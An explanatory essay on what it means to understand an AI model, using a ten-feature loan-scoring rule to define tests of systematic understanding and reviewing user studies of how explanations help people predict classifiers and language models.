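One person improved the profession classifier by switching off 55 of its features, and did not need to predict its answer for any individual to do so. A refused loan applicant may know exactly which debt to pay off but nothing else about the bank's network. Both might say that they understand the model, so asking what each of them can do is more informative than asking whether they understand it.

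### Understanding as an ability

A loan officer who can only repeat that an applicant's income was low and her debts were high doesn't understand the network's decision. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) reviews philosophical accounts that suggest which abilities are missing. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something happened can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words, and draw conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Stephen Grimm adds the ability to answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, and Henk de Regt adds the ability to make predictions. The loan officer may be unable to say what the network would decide for another applicant with the same income but no debts.

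Evans, who devised the toy language of ten names and ten predicates, proposed a similar condition on thought, called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, a person who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, that b is F, and so on. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one.

The constraint is about which thoughts a person can have, not whether she knows which are true. The loan officer satisfies it because she speaks English and can form the thought that the network would approve the sister, but she doesn't know whether it would. To understand the network in Hills's sense, she has to get the answer right, and for the right reason.

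Many philosophers conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, but Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that the abilities involved are the same cognitive abilities we find in ordinary knowledge of facts. If she is right, the loan officer may just be missing some facts about the network, and could work out the sister's case once she was told them. We can test the officer with the same questions on either view.

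Speith and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into six groups: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The abilities that matter depend on who wants to understand the system and why. In their example, an AI system ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to understand a single output, the hiring manager may need to know how the system generally uses information about applicants, and a developer needs to know how the code implements this.

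They favour abilities partly because researchers can test them. People's own reports of how well they understand something are a poor substitute for tests. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams, and found that participants consistently overestimated how well they understood the objects.

### A loan rule with ten features

Fodor and Pylyshyn's properties suggest more specific tests, which are easiest to see with an example. Suppose the bank's network reads ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants. Suppose also that the following points system gives the same decision as the network for all of them:

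| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| High income | 4 |
| Steady job | 3 |
| Owns a home | 2 |
| Has savings | 2 |
| Existing customer | 1 |
| Has a guarantor | 1 |
| Moved recently | −1 |
| Short credit history | −2 |
| Missed a payment | −3 |
| High debts | −4 |
| Both high debts and a guarantor | 3 more |

The network approves anyone with at least 5 points. In symbols, it approves an applicant if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + v·x₆x₁₀ ≥ t

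where each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the w's are the points for single features, v is the three extra points for having both a guarantor (x₆) and high debts (x₁₀), and t is the threshold of 5. The term with v is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. The explanation therefore consists of ten weights, one interaction and a threshold, or 12 numbers in all.

An applicant with a high income, a steady job and high debts gets 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 points, so the network refuses her. If she also had a guarantor, she would get 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points, and the network would approve her.

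### Four tests

We can test whether the loan officer's understanding is systematic by leaving one combination out of her practice cases. We give her the explanation and let her practise on applicants who have high debts or a guarantor, but never both. Then we ask her about applicants who have both. The explanation still includes the rule for this combination, because she could not otherwise know about the three extra points.

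A random selection of applicants would be a much weaker test. If she forgot the interaction, she would still get 963 of the 1,024 applicants right (94%) and make only about one mistake in a test of 20. But all 61 errors would be among the 256 applicants with both high debts and a guarantor, and she would get 24% of that group wrong. We should also compare her score with that of someone who knows nothing about the features. The network refuses 721 of the 1,024 applicants, so that person could score 70% by always answering "refused".

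Productivity is harder to test here, because no applicant has more than ten features. We could add an eleventh, such as having a pension, and tell her how many points it is worth. If it doesn't interact with the other features, this one number lets her score 1,024 new applicants, much as a speaker of Evans's language could use a new name with every predicate she knew. For a test with no upper limit, suppose the network takes off three points for every missed payment. We could let her practise on applicants who have missed one or two, then ask about someone who has missed six. The right answer is whatever the network does, so if it takes off no more points after the fourth missed payment, much as Elman's network failed to track clauses beyond about three levels, she needs to know that.

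We can also check whether she uses each part with the same meaning throughout. Suppose "high debts" means debts above £20,000. She uses this meaning when she subtracts the four points, but when she decides whether to add the three extra points, she takes "high debts" to mean debts larger than a year's income. If an applicant has a high income of £60,000, a steady job, debts of £25,000 and a guarantor, the loan officer would give him 4 + 3 − 4 + 1 = 4 points and predict a refusal, but the network gives him 7 and approves him. This is the same kind of mistake as using "slower than" for two different relations in one argument.

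A feature can have the same meaning in every case even if its effect varies. A guarantor adds one point for most applicants and four for those with high debts, but "has a guarantor" means the same thing for both groups. If we confused meaning with effect, every interaction between features would look like a failure of compositionality.

Finally, she should be able to draw conclusions that the explanation implies but doesn't state. Owning a home and being an existing customer together add three points, which cancels a missed payment. So an applicant with all three features gets the same decision as an otherwise identical applicant with none of them. Someone who had memorised all 1,024 decisions could confirm this by checking all 128 pairs of such applicants, but would have had no reason to expect it.

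### When there are as many numbers as applicants

The loan officer can learn this rule because it has only one interaction. If any group of features could interact, the score would be

score = Σ c_S × (the product of the x's in S)

where S stands for any group of features and c_S is the number of points for having all of them. There are ten single features, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on, up to the group of all ten. With the empty group, whose coefficient does the work of the threshold, that makes 1,024 coefficients.

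We can choose these coefficients to reproduce any list of 1,024 decisions, so the formula is no shorter than the list, and it is longer when measured in bits. The list takes 1,024 bits, one for each yes-or-no decision. At 8 bits per number, the coefficients take 8,192 bits. The rule with 12 numbers takes 96, plus 6 to specify which of the 45 pairs interacts.

A person could pass the test of withheld combinations on such a network only if she already had all the coefficients. Even if she knew the scores of 1,023 applicants, the last applicant's score could be anything. Yet the formula is compositional, because each feature has one meaning and the points always combine in the same way. An explanation can therefore have reusable parts without providing a systematic understanding of the model. To provide that understanding, it must also have few enough interactions that what someone learns about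 some combinations applies to others.

Allowing interactions between pairs but not larger groups gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 numbers, far fewer than 1,024 but still too many for most people to remember. Whether a person can use such an explanation depends on how it is organised and whether she can look at it while she works. Experiments are needed to test the effects of both.

### What makes an explanation hard to use

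Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose that the structure of an explanation affects how easily people can use it. They call its basic units cognitive chunks, which might be raw inputs, such as pixels, or something more meaningful, such as "chair" for a group of pixels. They suggest that the number of chunks, how they interact and the explanation's "level of compositionality" could all matter. For example, an explanation can define a new chunk from simpler ones and then use only the new chunk, which limits how much a reader has to process at once.

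Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested some of these ideas in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They invented aliens and told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods or medicines each alien needed. The explanations were lists of if-then rules that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, give it dairy or vegetables". Participants had to choose a suitable recommendation, check one that the system had supposedly made, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

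Each new chunk added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Going from one chunk to five could add over 20 seconds, while lengthening the explanation in other ways added about ten. But the number of chunks had no clear effect on accuracy. In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changes than to choose a recommendation.

In a study by Lage and colleagues, people were slower when a chunk had a name, by about 8 seconds with foods and 13 with medicines. The researchers had expected names to make people faster, because the rules could then use the name instead of repeating the whole condition. They suggest that named chunks may have made the explanation harder to scan.

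This result suggests that dividing an explanation into parts doesn't always help, but the experiment left out much of what makes parts useful. Each named chunk appeared only twice in the rules, so learning the name saved little reading. Every question required all the chunks, so people couldn't save time by skipping any. Each question was also about a new alien with its own rules, so nobody could reuse what they had learned. The experiment therefore measured how well people apply an explanation in front of them, and didn't test them on withheld combinations of parts.

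Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people use explanations they have to remember. They trained small neural networks to judge wines and mushrooms from six attributes each. Participants saw an explanation of the network as a set of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two, and then had to predict the network's decision or change one attribute to reverse it. In the main study, 340 people completed 27,600 trials.

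Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had fairly linear effects, and decision trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. So the best form of explanation depended on the model's behaviour as well as on the reader. People's predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it, but this was not true of weights. People also did worse at reversing a decision than at predicting one, because they had to reason backwards from the result they wanted.

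In a smaller study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud as they worked, and identified seven strategies. For example, some people who saw weights did approximate calculations. We therefore can't assume that everyone who gets an explanation will combine its parts as the designer intended, even if their answers are right. The study compared kinds of explanation and task, so it doesn't show how well people's understanding carried over to combinations they had not practised.

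### Predicting a model and stating its rule

Predicting a model's output from an explanation is called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for a different input. In both, she has to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which includes a user study with pictures of birds, notes that someone can name the bird correctly but fail to predict that the model will get it wrong.

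Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by using a task that nobody could solve with prior knowledge. They showed 200 people wiggly curves, each with a short section that contained either a peak or a valley. A simulated AI put curves with the peak in Class A and curves with the valley in Class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, which was a coloured band over the section that mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on another 20 without it. For some of them, the researchers shifted the band so that it covered only part of the right section:

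| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given completely accurate explanations averaged 69%, and guessing would give 50%, so even these explanations helped much less than one might expect. The average is misleading, because most people in that group either did very well or learned almost nothing. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, which someone guessing would do only about 0.6% of the time.

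Only 12 of those 23 could say what distinguished the two classes. Nine described a different pattern, and two said they had found none. Baer and colleagues note that the pattern is hard to put into words, so some of these people may have understood more than they could express. Others may have learned to connect a shape under the coloured band with a class without realising that this was the AI's rule.

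People's ratings of their own understanding were not a good guide either. With 55% overlap, their predictions were barely better than chance, but 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With complete overlap, 59% agreed.

Because the rule used only one feature, the experiment couldn't test people on combinations of features they hadn't seen in practice. The test curves were new, but they differed from the practice curves only in ways that didn't matter to the rule. The experiment therefore shows that a faithful explanation is not enough for many people to learn even a very simple rule, but not whether those who learned it could have combined it with another rule.

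### Explanations in ordinary English

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which people already know how to take apart and recombine. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how the model would answer an altered version of the question. Then they added GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and asked again.

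The explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the altered question changed an assumption of the original, as in "if there were no king of France but a president instead", people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

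Participants' written comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a general criterion that the model also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that certain programs provide school lunches to eligible students and used this to predict the model's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but did not help. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant reasonably but wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

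A person can pass the test of drawing inferences from an explanation and still fail to predict the model if the explanation doesn't describe what the model does. Hong and Roth don't claim that GPT-4's explanations are faithful. GPT-4 is an old model and the sample was small, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

Their altered questions come closer to testing systematicity than the other experiments do, because participants had to apply an explanation to a related case. But they altered the questions by substituting words, adding facts or changing assumptions, not by recombining parts that participants had already practised. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) applies the same approach to tasks where a model writes longer texts, and considers whether explanations help people form a mental model they can use in new cases.

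Since experiments on people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in their place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a simulator may predict the other model's answer without using the explanation, simply because it would have given the same answer itself. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model that stood in for people agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, when random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Replacing people with language models is therefore a poor way to find out what people understand.

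Researchers could test this directly by using the loan rule with ten features, keeping applicants with both high debts and a guarantor out of the practice cases, and reporting people's accuracy on those applicants separately. A second group could practise on the same cases without an explanation, to show how much people can work out from examples alone. Lake and Baroni's participants did something similar when they interpreted new instructions in an invented language, so we know people can recombine parts they have just learned. But we don't know how well they can do this with explanations of trained models.

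### When only one decision matters

The refused applicant may not need any of these abilities. She wants to know why the network refused her, and she can learn from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her with a guarantor. Requiring her to predict its decisions about a thousand other people seems excessive.

She has some understanding, but it is very limited. Suppose she has a high income, a steady job and high debts, so a guarantor would raise her score from 3 to 7. Her brother also has a steady job and high debts, but his income is low, so his score is −1. If she advises him to find a guarantor too, his score will only rise to 3 and he will be refused again. The contrast was true of her, but she couldn't learn from it how the network treats guarantors in general.

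It therefore makes more sense to adjust the requirement to what a person needs than to drop it. This fits the weaker version of the generality constraint, which requires only a reasonable range of related thoughts, and Hills's condition, which covers only relevantly similar cases. The applicant needs to know about changes she could make herself. The loan officer needs to know about other applicants, and an auditor may need to know about every combination of features that could lead to unfair treatment. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Flach, 2021) similarly treats understanding as a spectrum that depends on the explanation and on the person's background knowledge.

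However, we have to choose the range of cases before we test the person. Otherwise, we could dismiss any case she got wrong as irrelevant, and everyone would count as understanding every model.

### Experts who can't state the rule

Suppose a loan officer has worked with the network for twenty years and can tell at a glance what it will decide. She doesn't add up points and couldn't list the features. She seems to see each applicant as a whole, a little like the people in Baer and colleagues' experiment who predicted well but described the wrong pattern. If understanding requires thinking in terms of parts, she doesn't understand the network, even though she predicts its decisions better than anyone else at the bank.

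The four tests don't imply this, because most of them depend on her answers and not on how she reaches them. If she is right about applicants with combinations of features she has never seen, her ability is systematic however she reaches her answers. If she relies on a large store of remembered applicants, she will probably treat someone with high debts and a guarantor like the debtors she knows, and testing her on that withheld combination will show this. But as with a trained network, her success wouldn't prove that she represents the features separately.

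The expert's understanding is still incomplete for some purposes. Speith and colleagues treat explaining and predicting as different abilities, and she can only predict. She can teach a new colleague only by example, and she can't tell an auditor whether the network's reason for refusing someone was legitimate. A bank that wants to justify its decisions needs someone who can state the reasons, even if that person predicts more slowly.

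### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often use explanations they know to be false. A physicist may, for example, ignore air resistance when she explains how a stone falls. Some critics say that explanations of opaque models are necessarily false and that we should therefore avoid these models in high-stakes cases. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science relies on idealizations like the physicist's and has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth. The task is to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

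We could idealize the loan rule by leaving out the interaction. The remaining 11 numbers are easier to learn and give the right decision for 94% of applicants, including everyone without a guarantor. But if the bank gave this version to applicants with both high debts and a guarantor, it would mislead many of them about whether to apply. Whether the simplification is harmless or deceptive therefore depends on who relies on it and for what.

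A person who uses an idealization should therefore know roughly where it stops working. A physicist knows not to ignore air resistance when the falling object is a feather. A loan officer with the shorter rule understands the network reasonably well if she knows that the rule is unreliable for people with both debts and guarantors. If she doesn't know this, she will be just as confident about those applicants as about any others. Testing her on withheld combinations and asking how sure she is would show whether she knows where the rule fails.

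Even the full points system, which matches every decision, may be wrong about how the network works. The network might instead have a separate hidden unit for each common type of applicant. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject as a whole, from explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens. It argues that explanations added to a model after training can, under certain conditions, give us objectual understanding in a weak sense. On stricter accounts, they can't give us explanatory understanding, because that requires knowing how the model actually works and not just how it might work.

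Which of these a person needs depends on what she wants to do. The loan officer can predict decisions with the points system even if the network has no internal constituent for income. A developer who wants to edit the network's hidden vectors to stop it penalising recent moves needs to know which part of them to change, so the parts of her explanation must match parts of the model.

### Understanding a model with exceptions

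All of this assumes that the network follows a rule that someone could state briefly. If it behaves unsystematically, a simple explanation of it is false, and a person who reasons correctly from that explanation will make wrong predictions. For example, Lake and Baroni's network does worse with some colours than with others. Someone who didn't know this would have a simpler account of the network than Goodale and Mascarenhas do, but would understand it less well.

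We can have a systematic understanding of an unsystematic model when its exceptions follow a pattern of their own. If the loan network wrongly refused everyone who had savings and a short credit history, we could add this to the explanation as another rule, and the loan officer could apply it to applicants she had never seen. The explanation would be longer and less elegant, but she could still pass all four tests.

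Exceptions without a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose the network departs from the points system for scattered individual applicants. Identifying each one takes ten bits, one for each feature. The rule itself takes 102 bits, so the rule plus a list of exceptions is shorter than the full list of 1,024 decisions only if there are at most 92 exceptions, or 9% of applicants. A more efficient code would raise this limit somewhat. Beyond it, we might as well list every decision.

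Even a few such exceptions make the test of withheld combinations unfair. If nothing about the other applicants indicates that the network will refuse this one, a person could not predict the refusal, however well she understood the rest. Her mistake would be due to the network, not to a failure to recombine what she knows. She can still know how often the rule fails and whether it fails more often for unfamiliar applicants, so she can judge when to trust her prediction and when to run the network.
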